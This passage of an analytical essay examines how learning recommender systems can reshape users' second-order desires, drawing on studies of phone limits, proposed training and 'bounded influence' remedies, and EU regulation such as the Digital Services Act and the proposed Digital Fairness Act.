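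Their point helps with the hardest version of Nadia's story, in which she comes to approve of wanting burgers. If she had eaten the stew for a month and found it dull, she would have had evidence against her old wish, but a badge for her fiftieth order gave her no such evidence. Someone investigating the app could therefore ask what she learned during the year, as well as whether she now approves. The answer might be mixed, since a cheerful caption could have led her to think, fairly, that she had been too strict with herself. A feed that rarely shows salad also gives her few chances to discover that she likes it.

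People judge some sources less strictly than others. Niker and colleagues call this pre-authorisation, in which a person gives certain people or institutions easier access to her decisions. In their studies, which used short invented scenarios, participants considered an influence less undue when it came from a source that shared their worldview. Pre-authorisation saves effort, and it does no harm if the source deserves the trust. Niker and colleagues suggest that people may treat apps they use constantly in the same way. If so, people who have had good dinner suggestions from a meal app for months could scrutinise its loan offers very little.

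Judgement might also weaken through lack of practice. Niker and colleagues compare some nudges to parents who remove every obstacle a teenager faces, so that she makes good decisions without learning how to make them. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* similarly describes autonomy as a capacity that people develop by deliberating and learning from the results. A recommender leaves the final choice to the user, but only among options it has already filtered. But the essay also quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought civilisation advances by increasing the number of operations people can perform without thinking. Someone who lets software pick her music while she writes a novel, for example, has probably lost nothing she cares about.

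Neither work measures whether recommenders make people worse at judging. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, proposes starting with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, an existing psychological questionnaire. It covers how well a person's actions fit her sense of herself, how interested she is in her own experience, and how far she resists outside control. Averaging the scores of many users could show how well a recommender respects their autonomy. The first scale has a weakness, though, because Nadia's desires at both levels agree after the year of captions, so she might score better than when they still conflicted.

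Niker and colleagues cite Moment as an example of a helpful app. With users' permission, it shows them how much they have used their phones and reminds them of the goal they set, which gives them evidence to judge by.

### Hao, Farah and learning from a feed

People can learn about themselves from what a system recommends to them. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. His attraction to men has faded into the background of his life. Then he notices that much of his social media feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people. He concludes that he behaves like a member of that community, and begins to want to present himself as one and explore his bisexuality. Brown counts this as one way recommenders can help people become their authentic selves. A record of someone's behaviour may include things they never told their friends.

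The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" about one's own mind. Brown recounts Doyle's example of Amazon's Halo band, a health device that predicted its wearer's emotions from tone of voice. It would be strange for a man to say he is angry on the basis of the band's prediction. Such systems make predictions from the behaviour of similar people, as an insurer does. But Doyle argues that what a person believes, wants and intends is up to him, so if he just accepts the prediction, he is no longer making up his own mind.

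Brown replies that Doyle's argument covers only cases of pure deference. Hao uses his feed to raise questions he has to answer himself, such as whether he should explore his bisexuality. Brown adds that evidence about similar people can sensibly guide even very personal decisions. Someone wondering whether to have a child might reasonably ask how parenthood has suited people like her.

This reply is convincing about what Hao decides to do, but less convincing about the belief he starts from. In Brown's telling, Hao concludes from his feed alone that he behaves like other LGBTQ+ people. But the posts might have appeared because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. Brown thinks it would do Hao little harm if he were wrong, since he already knew he was bisexual and can think about what that means to him whatever caused the posts.

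Farah, the progressive Muslim whose feed led her to avoid her conservative relatives, has more to lose. If the posts reflected only her neighbourhood, she is trying to overcome a trait she doesn't have. Her ability to regulate herself is intact. She noticed what the feed was showing her, judged it against the person she wanted to be, and acted. But she was relying on false information about herself, so more reflection would have protected her only if it had led her to doubt her explanation of the feed.

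An explanation from the platform could have helped, but "users like you engaged with this" would not have been enough. Brown argues that people need to know whether "like you" refers to their behaviour or to where they live. He also sees a risk in giving people too much control. If the journalist Ellie House had received only what she asked for, she would probably never have seen the "sapphic" playlist that helped prompt her to question her sexuality.

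### Acting on a judgement

People often keep doing things they disapprove of. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much difference it makes to give them a way to stop. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day in total.

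The researchers randomly gave 60% of participants the option of setting a daily limit for each app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people couldn't raise it when tempted. When time ran out, the phone closed the app. Some people could then get more time at once, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not get more time at all. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, though the surveys encouraged people to choose limits that matched their stated ideals. Separately, a randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

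| Effect | Limits | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use while in force | 22 minutes less (16%) | 56 minutes less (39%) |
| Daily use in the three weeks after payment ended | – | 19 minutes less |
| Daily use in the three weeks after that | – | 12 minutes less |
| Gap between actual and ideal phone use | About 5 percentage points smaller | About 9 percentage points smaller |
| Well-being (standard deviations) | 0.04 higher, not statistically significant | 0.09 higher |

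The limits saved people an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They would have saved 53 minutes a day if people had never extended them. About 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the phone, where people had been less likely to set limits. Of the people offered limits, 89% at some point set one tight enough that it would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks of the study, after the surveys had ended. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

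Allcott and colleagues explain the results with a model of temptation. Let *x* be the amount of time someone spends on an app and *u*(*x*) the value she places on that time in advance. When the time comes, she chooses as if the value were *u*(*x*) + *γx*, where *γ* is the strength of the temptation. For Nadia's video feed, suppose *u*(*x*) = 3*x* − *x*²/2, with *x* counted in blocks of ten minutes. In advance, she would choose three blocks, or 30 minutes. If *γ* is 2, she watches for 50 minutes. If she expects *γ* to be only 1, she predicts that she will watch for 40 minutes.

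Nadia wants a limit because she expects to watch for longer than she would choose in advance, but she underestimates how much longer. Participants with neither limits nor payment also slightly underestimated their future use, by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Using the model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

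Setting a limit looks much like having what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Someone who expects a craving and arranges to be locked out wants that craving not to be the desire that moves her, though she may not mind having it. The model requires only that she would choose one thing in advance and chooses another at the time, so she needn't have any desires about her desires. The earlier choice also isn't always the one she identifies with. A person who limits YouTube out of guilt and then decides that the guilt was silly has changed her mind rather than lost control.

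Changes of mind probably don't explain most of the result, since so many people kept their limits for weeks and reported that their use had moved closer to their ideal. Still, the experiment is better evidence that people's behaviour conflicts with their plans than that they wish they had different desires. The limits also blocked whole apps, including messages from friends, so the 31% doesn't measure how much use learning recommenders cause.

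### Pauses, prompts and teenagers' controls

In a later policy paper, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain why a short delay might work. If temptation fades quickly, someone who has to decide whether to use an app two minutes from now will make a choice closer to the one she would have made in advance. She can still open the app if she really needs to. They also note that short videos have become far more popular since their experiment.

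*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested interruptions on short-video feeds. For a week, 104 people used an Android app that intervened after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts. The intervention, selected at random, was a pop-up suggesting a break, dots that gradually covered the video, or phone vibrations that grew stronger. Half of the time, people stopped within 7 seconds of the pop-up, 28 seconds of the first vibration, or 56 seconds of the first dots.

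People with low self-control responded better to the pop-up than to the vibration, while the two worked about equally well for people with high self-control. Designers often favour subtle obstacles because hard lockouts annoy people, but Meinhardt and colleagues warn that subtle obstacles may not work for the users who most need help. Every long session in the study triggered some intervention, so the results do not show how long people would have scrolled without one. In about 14% of cases, people began another long session within five minutes, and the app did not record shorter sessions.

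Meinhardt and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that sleepy people were more likely to accept a prompt to stop but less likely to act on it. Nadia may be in this position at half past eight, when she could agree with a message about her resolution and still order the burger.

Evidence about teenagers' control of their feeds is thinner. Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026) describes Cameron Moy's review of the five platforms most popular with teenagers. He found nine common kinds of control, but they were limited, and outsiders understood little about how they changed what people saw. The review does not show how many teenagers use these controls. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a study of TikTok, cites research finding that people of any age rarely adopted features for limiting unwanted content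 because the features were hard to use or did not work well.

Limits that users set for themselves may also suit teenagers less well than adults. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled preferences about how much social media is good for them, and so may see little reason to limit their use. Teenagers can still have opinions about their feeds. Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues worked with Irish teenagers aged 15 to 18 in *Teens, Algorithms, and a Seat at the Table* to examine how recommendation algorithms work and how they help and harm young people.

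### Whether knowing is enough

The payment experiment suggests that people can understand how an app influences them and still not allow for it. Participants correctly predicted that using their phones less for three weeks would make them use their phones less afterwards, so they understood that their current use affected their later use. They also learned of the payment three weeks before it began. Someone acting on that understanding would have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants reduced their use in advance by only about five minutes a day, roughly 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit.

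Feeling in control is also a weak guide to how well people regulate their use. Before the Netflix study, participants generally felt in control of their time on the service, yet turning off autoplay substantially reduced their viewing. They may still have been in control, because someone can know that autoplay makes her watch more and be glad of it. Participants disagreed about whether turning it off was worth losing the convenience.

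Knowing that a system learns from you can also be a burden. *PILOT* (2025), a paper on tools for designing one's own feed, cites research showing that some people do not realise an algorithm selects what they see. Others form theories about it and avoid posts they would otherwise enjoy, for fear of changing what it shows them next. They gain more influence over what they see later but are less free to follow their curiosity now. If their theory is wrong, as Farah's may be, they miss those posts without gaining that influence.

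Education may still help. Allcott and colleagues mention forthcoming experimental evidence that digital wellness courses reduced college students' self-reported signs of addiction. But none of these studies tested whether informing people protects their second-order desires from a recommender that keeps learning. The limits experiment does show that people can make good use of self-knowledge when they can act on it a day in advance.

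### Users with less capacity

Suppose a meal app suggests a bottle of wine with dinner. Most adults can easily decline, but one customer has stopped drinking after years of dependence and struggles to refuse late at night. If the app shows every customer the same wine banner, the company has been careless at worst. If the app learns that he accepts wine after eleven o'clock and so offers it to him more often then, its success depends on his difficulty refusing.

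He resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He notices the craving and judges it correctly, but he cannot reliably act on his judgement. A suggestion that is acceptable for others becomes undue influence on him when it works because of this inability and the company could reasonably have known about it, for example from a request to hide alcohol in the app. Graff treats undue influence as negligence, so on this view the company need not have intended to exploit him.

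A company could try to protect such people by listing vulnerable groups. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, criticise this approach for chatbots that act as caring companions. A person may be in no special danger in January but very vulnerable in March, after a divorce or a diagnosis. A company that relies on a list will fail to protect her while restricting others who need no protection, and being labelled fragile can itself be harmful. They propose assessing the situation instead, including the person's condition, the subject, how the relationship is developing, and the system's design and incentives. Any special treatment should last only as long as the situation.

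The proposal suits recommenders in one respect. Distress and tiredness come and go, and the wine offer is dangerous because of the man's history and the time of night. But a meal app has much less evidence of a user's state than a chatbot in which someone describes her grief. To detect distress, the app would have to collect more information about people when they are most vulnerable, the same information it would need to exploit them. The company can avoid some of this by not letting the software learn from certain responses, such as late-night orders of alcohol.

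Xu and colleagues still take age into account. Their main worry about children is that a system will shape what they expect from relationships before they can question it. This influence often doesn't show in the conversation, so an assessment of the situation alone would miss it. It is similarly hard to tell whether a child who cheerfully taps on every video an app suggests loves the videos or has never considered whether she wants to keep watching.

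Apparent consent can be poor evidence of autonomy. Suppose 90% of people who have thought about a suggestion accept it, and so do 90% of people who have not. We then can't tell from someone's acceptance which group they belong to. Acceptance is evidence of autonomy only if people who can notice, judge and refuse an influence respond differently from people who can't. If an adult asks a recommender in the morning to hide wine at night, his request is much better evidence of what he wants than his tapping "accept" on a wine suggestion at eleven that night.

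Not every influence on a child is undue, though. A library app that suggests the next book in a series shapes her tastes before she can assess them, as parents and teachers do. A reasonable test is whether the influence leaves her better or worse able to judge for herself later. A series of books gives her something to compare and eventually outgrow. A feed that removes every stopping point gives her less practice at deciding when she has had enough. This matters more for her than for Nadia because she has had less practice to begin with.

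### Whether capable users are responsible for themselves

There is a case for companies protecting only children and people in difficulty. Adults know that apps compete for their time, and many manage well. In the limits experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants, though they added more than 100 for 13%. Forcing the same restrictions on everyone would annoy many people and treat competent adults as if they could not run their own lives.

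That is a good reason to let people choose their own limits, but it does not relieve companies of responsibility. Allcott and colleagues note that people rarely use the limits built into their phones and apps, partly because the settings are buried in menus. When the researchers offered people limits and helped them choose, nearly nine in ten set them. An unused control is therefore weak evidence that someone is happy without it. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of custom feeds on the social network Bluesky, adds that working out and stating one's preferences takes effort, which fits poorly with looking at a feed for entertainment.

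Self-control also cannot solve every problem. Allcott and colleagues describe people who would prefer that a platform did not exist but stay on it because everyone else is there. Such a person may have excellent self-control and still be unable to get what she wants by leaving on her own.

One party's responsibility need not reduce the other's, as with Frankfurt's willing addict and the person who addicted him. Even if Nadia is at fault for never looking at the settings, the company may also be at fault for what it does to customers who never look. The company can also act with much less effort, since it can change a default once for everyone, whereas each user has to keep her resolution every evening. Henry reports in *Will Meta's changes really protect young users?* that Meta has agreed to make such changes for teenagers, with time caps and an end to autoplay.

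Learning also makes self-regulation harder, because the system can find ways around the limits a user sets. Suppose Nadia does everything a responsible user could and sets the app to hide burgers after six. The software still adjusts its offers to increase sales. It may learn that she accepts a burger offer at a quarter to six, or that she buys nachos, which she never thought to hide. It can get around her resolution without detecting it. She would then have to notice the new pattern, decide what she thought of it and change the settings again, and the software could keep trying alternatives for as long as she used the app.

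## Designs and rules that protect second-order desires

Nadia's setting to hide burgers failed because the app was still trying to increase orders. The company could find out more about what she wants to want, train its software without rewarding it for changing her, or let her give instructions that the software must follow. Legislators can require some of these measures and ban some designs. A remedy for one of her problems may not help with another. Keeping burgers off her screen would help on the evenings when she wishes she didn't want one, but it wouldn't make her think about her nightly milkshake or prevent captions from weakening that wish.

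### Asking people what they want to want

Brown suggests that platforms could survey their users and use the answers to personalise feeds. He adds that the benefit depends on asking the right questions, how often people reply, and how far the platform lets the replies override its predictions of engagement.

A survey could ask users which of their pleasures are guilty (they wish they didn't like them) and which are righteous (they are glad they do). Ashton and Franklin extend this distinction to dislikes, which gives four categories. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them.

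| | Likes it | Dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Content with that | Righteous pleasure: a song she is proud to love | Righteous hatred: a vegetarian's disgust at meat |
| Wishes it were otherwise | Guilty pleasure: Nadia's burgers | Guilty hatred: mushrooms |

A recommender that could place each item correctly in the table could play the song and stop recommending burgers to Nadia. That placement still wouldn't show that she wanted to lose her taste for them because, as Ashton and Franklin point out, people don't always want to get rid of a guilty pleasure. Someone can be embarrassed by her love of bad detective series and have no intention of giving them up.

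People also have preferences about how their tastes change, which Ashton and Franklin call "preference-change preferences". Nadia might be glad to grow fond of lentils because the app suggested better recipes, but not because it made her ashamed of her weight. Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content, though not about its effects on them.

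This consent would be hard to get. One caption about treating yourself has almost no effect on Nadia, so asking her about each one would produce hundreds of meaningless yeses. It would make more sense to ask once, before the captions began, whether she minded suggestions that might make her fonder of burgers. But a system that learns which captions work as it goes has no plan to make her fonder of burgers that it could disclose beforehand.

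The app could also learn which wording of the question gets the most people to agree. The company can prevent that by fixing the wording and keeping the answers out of the training data. It is harder to stop the app from changing the second-order desires themselves, a risk that Ashton and Franklin concede. If the app always follows Nadia's latest answer, it has the same incentive as before to get a different answer from her next year.

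Asking Nadia therefore works well for the burgers, which she already wishes she didn't want, but poorly for the captions. It may be most useful for the milkshake. Being asked "You've had a milkshake on 22 of the last 30 evenings. Should we keep suggesting it?" would give her a chance to form a view, which the checkout never did. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could show people what it has inferred about their tastes, with examples from their own history, and let them correct it. If someone's viewing suggests a taste for 1970s musicals but she says she has none, the system can treat the viewing as an anomaly. Brown similarly suggests telling a user in a survey that she often engages with content popular with a certain group, and asking whether she would like more.

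Many people ignore such questions. Brown quotes research finding that users often "simply don't see the value in engaging" with controls, but he notes that the research covered existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind. He also describes more ambitious designs. Recommenders built on language models could discuss a person's feed with her. Under a scheme called middleware, people could plug rankings from outside organisations into their accounts. A diabetes charity that offered a ranking would have no stake in Nadia's orders. But it might have strong views about what she should eat, and if its software learned from her taps, it would learn to recommend burgers too.

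### Removing the reward for changing people

A system that plans ahead can gain by changing what people want, and asking them questions does not remove that incentive. Several researchers have tried to remove it during training.

According to Ashton and Franklin's summary, Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a recommender should choose items for the user as she would have been if she had never used it. If Omar had never used the meal app, he would still accept 40% of burger suggestions and 50% of salad suggestions. The app uses those rates even if his tastes have changed, so it scores ten burger suggestions as 4 orders and ten salad suggestions as 5. It therefore suggests salads, and it can't raise its score by giving him a taste for burgers.

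Because the system goes by what Omar would want if he had never used the app, it is bad at keeping up with changes in his tastes. If a random trial introduces him to Korean food and he loves it, the software has no reason to suggest it again, because the Omar who never used the app has never tasted it. The company also has to estimate the tastes of this hypothetical Omar. It could keep some customers on a plain menu for comparison, but it would learn about the average customer rather than about Omar. Removing the incentive to change people also does not stop the software from changing them by accident.

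In 2022, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed a related method that identifies the causal path through which a changed preference would raise the system's score, and stops the system from using that path as a means to its goal.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues penalised preference shifts directly in their simulation. They treated the shifts a user would have undergone with random recommendations as natural, and penalised departures from those. Ashton and Franklin think penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising, but they find this definition of the right kind unsatisfactory and conclude that causal analysis alone is not enough. Some people want the change that a recommender brings about, and none of the three methods involves asking them whether they do.

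### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 paper in which Kanwal and Tran set out their theory of changing preferences, proposes limiting influence rather than eliminating it. Their "bounded influence" rule compares what a person comes to want under a given system with what she would have come to want under some alternative, which they call the baseline. The gap at time *t* is

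Δ(*t*) = *d*(average preferences under the system, average preferences under the baseline)

where *d* is some measure of distance. The rule sets two limits. The gaps at all times, added together, must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed a limit *δ*.

Suppose Omar's taste for burgers, defined as his chance of accepting a burger suggestion, changes slowly. It is 0.40 when he joins and is measured every week for five weeks. A burger app raises it by 0.05 a week, to 0.65. A diet app, which he has asked to help him lose the taste, lowers it by 0.05 a week, to 0.15. Let *B* be 0.50, *δ* be 0.15, and *d* be the plain difference between two numbers.

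With no app, his taste would stay at 0.40. Compared with that, the burger app produces gaps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75, so it breaks both limits. The table repeats the calculation for both apps and two other baselines.

| Baseline | Burger app | Diet app |
|---|---|---|
| No app (taste stays at 0.40) | Total 0.75, largest gap 0.25: breaks both limits | Total 0.75, largest gap 0.25: breaks both limits |
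| Random suggestions (taste rises to 0.525) | Total 0.375, largest gap 0.125: within both limits | Total 1.125, largest gap 0.375: breaks both limits |
| A dietitian (taste falls to 0.15) | Total 1.50, largest gap 0.50: breaks both limits | No gap: within both limits |

If the baseline is random suggestions, the rule permits the app that gives Omar a craving he didn't want and forbids the one he asked for help. If the baseline is a dietitian, it does the reverse. If the baseline is no app, it forbids both equally, because it measures only how far Omar changes, not in which direction. Choosing the baseline therefore means deciding which changes in Omar count as normal, and measuring Omar can't settle which ones should.

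Kanwal and Tran accept this and say that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. Educational software, for example, might be compared with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention suits the prevention of manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where a person's current course harms her. Under that baseline, a system that cured Frankfurt's unwilling addict would quickly use up its budget. One answer is to let people choose their own baseline when they sign up. Omar joined to eat better, so he would presumably choose the dietitian, but the rule would still depend on asking him.

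Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each gap as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but their formula limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment. The burger app never moves Omar by more than 0.05 a week, yet it breaks the limit in the fourth week, when his gap from the no-app baseline reaches 0.20. An app that moved him by 0.15 in the first week and then stopped would stay within the limit. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's. The budget also counts a lasting change again every week, so a shift of 0.05 that never grows uses up the whole 0.50 in ten weeks. That may be right for a craving, but it seems too strict for an app that once introduced someone to a composer.

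The effect of bounded influence depends on which preferences the company measures. If the company tracks only Nadia's taste for burgers, it will miss captions that change her opinion of that taste. If it also tracks what she wants to want, bounded influence would restrain the captions directly, without relying on her to object. Bounded influence does nothing about the burger at half past eight, though, because the screen works through a desire she already has, and there may be no change in her preferences to limit.

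Kanwal and Tran have a separate constraint for that, inner coherence, which limits how much conflict a system may cause between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. Used alone, it would favor the captions, because the conflict ends once Nadia stops minding about burgers. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, depends on whether the person, as she is at the end, would have preferred a different course. After a year of badges, Nadia would not. So these two constraints protect her only if bounded influence stops the app from changing the standards she judges by. The paper sketches a theory and doesn't test it on users. It doesn't specify the distance measure, the limits or the baseline, and it suggests stricter requirements for systems with more influence.

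### Instructions that survive a lapse

Some platforms now let people say what they want in plain language. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that let a user describe her interests and give feedback in her own words. A language model interprets what she writes, and her recommendations can change within the same session. The system can then use second-order desires that clicks can't convey, such as "Show me less of this, even if I keep watching it."

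Meta also says that it combines these instructions with the signals it already uses. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, therefore asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the person does next. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

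Suppose Nadia's app ranks dishes by how often she accepts them, which gives burgers 0.40 and salads 0.20. She writes "fewer burgers, please", and the app takes 0.25 off the burgers' score, which leaves 0.15 and puts salads first. But the app treats her request as one signal among many and halves the deduction whenever she orders a burger. After one burger order, the burgers' score rises to 0.275 and they rank first again.

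If a user lapses after telling an app to stop showing her something, the lapse is bad evidence that she has changed her mind. She gave the instruction because she expected to lapse, so an app that drops it when she does fails her when she needs it. Trattner argues that platforms should keep an explicit pause or removal in force for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. If she only asks to see less of something, the platform could still adapt to her behaviour, as long as it made clear that the request works this way. He also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the useful ones, and to be told what the platform will show instead.

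Existing controls often offer only limited protection. TikTok states that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Loupia (2026) reports in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* that someone who presses "Not interested" under a weight-loss video may still see others like it. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but the feed then starts learning from their behaviour again. If Nadia reset her meal app but kept ordering burgers, it would soon recommend them again.

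A binding instruction could trap someone who really has changed her mind, so a platform can make it easy to cancel but delay the cancellation to protect her from impulse. The phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested took a day to change, and most people who had the option kept using them.

Trattner proposes testing whether such controls work as promised, for example by checking whether an excluded topic comes back early. He acknowledges that better controls cannot replace safe defaults, because some people never open the settings. Controls also help only people who already have a view. Nadia would never think to write an instruction about the milkshake, and after a year of captions she would withdraw the one about burgers herself.

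### The right to switch personalisation off

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which is already in force, requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Article 27 requires a wider range of platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. Trattner notes that neither article gives people a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it judges whether platforms comply with the Act.

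Australia has proposed something similar. Its "my feed, my way" initiative would require platforms to let people opt out of the algorithm and see a feed centred on friends, family and pages they follow. The plan was not yet law when eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* described it in September 2026.

Opting out takes one decision, after which the system can no longer fit its suggestions to the user's weaknesses. Few people may want to do it. eNCA cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. The rest may like their feeds, but they could choose only between keeping personalised recommendations and switching them off. Someone who wants recommendations that serve her better than her impulses do has good reason to reject both options.

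The replacement feed also has to put something first. A meal app that ranked dishes by overall popularity would use no profile of Nadia, but it might still show her burgers because many other people order them. It could not rank the stew first based on her wish to want it. Turning off personalization would spare her further captions chosen for their effect on people like her, but once those captions had worked, she would see no reason to turn it off.

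### Proceedings against TikTok

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, whether or not users take any action themselves. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how the Commission has applied these duties to TikTok's recommender. In February 2026, the Commission published preliminary findings on addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, and in July it published further findings on the protection of minors. In November it turned to the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed responds to a person's earlier interactions by showing a run of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

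Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the European Commission found in February that constantly rewarding people with new content could push them into "autopilot mode". This is close to the worry that users miss occasions to reflect. The Commission suggested that TikTok change the app's design or risk a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

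All three sets of findings were still preliminary in November 2026, so TikTok has not yet had to change anything because of them. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, welcomes the November case but argues that real reform needs binding design rules rather than quick fixes. She draws on Amnesty International research that found TikTok's feed could lead children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content.

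### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed such rules on 11 November 2026. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive dates from before the attention economy and personalisation. The Act would replace the Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It is not yet law, and *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council had still to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act, proposed the same autumn, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

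Several of its provisions would matter to Nadia. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal calls continuing to use a service a "transactional decision". If someone meant to go to bed but watched another episode, the law would cover that decision.

Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices already covered by consumer and data protection law. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 10 as worded does not require significant harm. Ten listed practices would be illegal in all circumstances, including repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. That could apply to an app that makes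 a new offer each time someone refuses a burger, although the list targets interface design and a court might see a fresh discount as ordinary selling.

Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, it would let adults turn off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. As under the AI Act's ban, a company could not excuse a feature by saying that its software had found it. Sibony and colleagues also list a ban on conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. Nadia might be able to rely on that ban if she turned off one compulsive feature and the app learned to replace it with another.

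The main dispute is whether users should have to turn addictive design features off or turn them on. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes that the European Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, with tedious controls that turn people against the law. She advises European Digital Rights, a group that campaigned for stricter rules. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported action on addictive design preferred that people opt in to such features.

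The default matters most for people who have no view. If autoplay is on by default, only people who already object to it will turn it off. Turning it off by default makes everyone decide once whether they want it, which restores the pause for reflection that autoplay removes. People who like autoplay would have to turn it back on, but that takes only one tap. Since the controls on phones and apps also go largely unused, off by default looks like the better rule for protecting second-order desires.

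The proposal offers less protection against software that finds people's weak moments. Under it, circumstances can make a consumer vulnerable, as can age or disability, but only if the circumstances are grave, so Nadia's tiredness would still be unlikely to qualify. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising omits it.

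### What the law means by autonomy

European legislators claim to protect autonomy. Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, argues that autonomy is the standard behind EU rules on dark patterns, which he defines as online designs that exploit people's biases. The Digital Services Act refers to people's ability to make "autonomous and informed choices or decisions". Brenncke bases his account of autonomy on the principle that consumers can decide for themselves when they have the right information, and he sorts violations into six categories. One is getting people to enter contracts without reflection, and one-tap ordering comes close to this.

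This idea is narrower than Frankfurt's or Dworkin's. Nadia can know the price, the calories and the company's motives, take a minute to think, and still act on a desire she wishes she didn't have.

In *Beyond possessive agency*, Mbioh (2025) makes a more basic objection. He argues that British and EU laws treat a person's will as something inside her, and a platform as a tool that carries it out. On that view, an off switch gives control back to the user. But if a recommender helps to form her will, it has also influenced the person who decides whether to use the switch. Mbioh goes too far when he calls the gap between what these systems predict and what people do negligible. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, barely half of the participants chose the article that a model predicted they would most want to read. His argument doesn't depend on that claim, though, and it fits the example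 of the captions well, since Nadia would leave the switch alone as a result of how they had changed her.

The duty to assess risks under Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the closest the Act comes to a remedy for feeds that change what users want to want, because it applies whether or not any user complains. A regulator could ask a large platform to record what new users want to want and check a year later whether its feed had changed that. The European Commission's findings against TikTok concern mental health and well-being, and the Commission has so far not treated a change in what people want to want as a separate risk.
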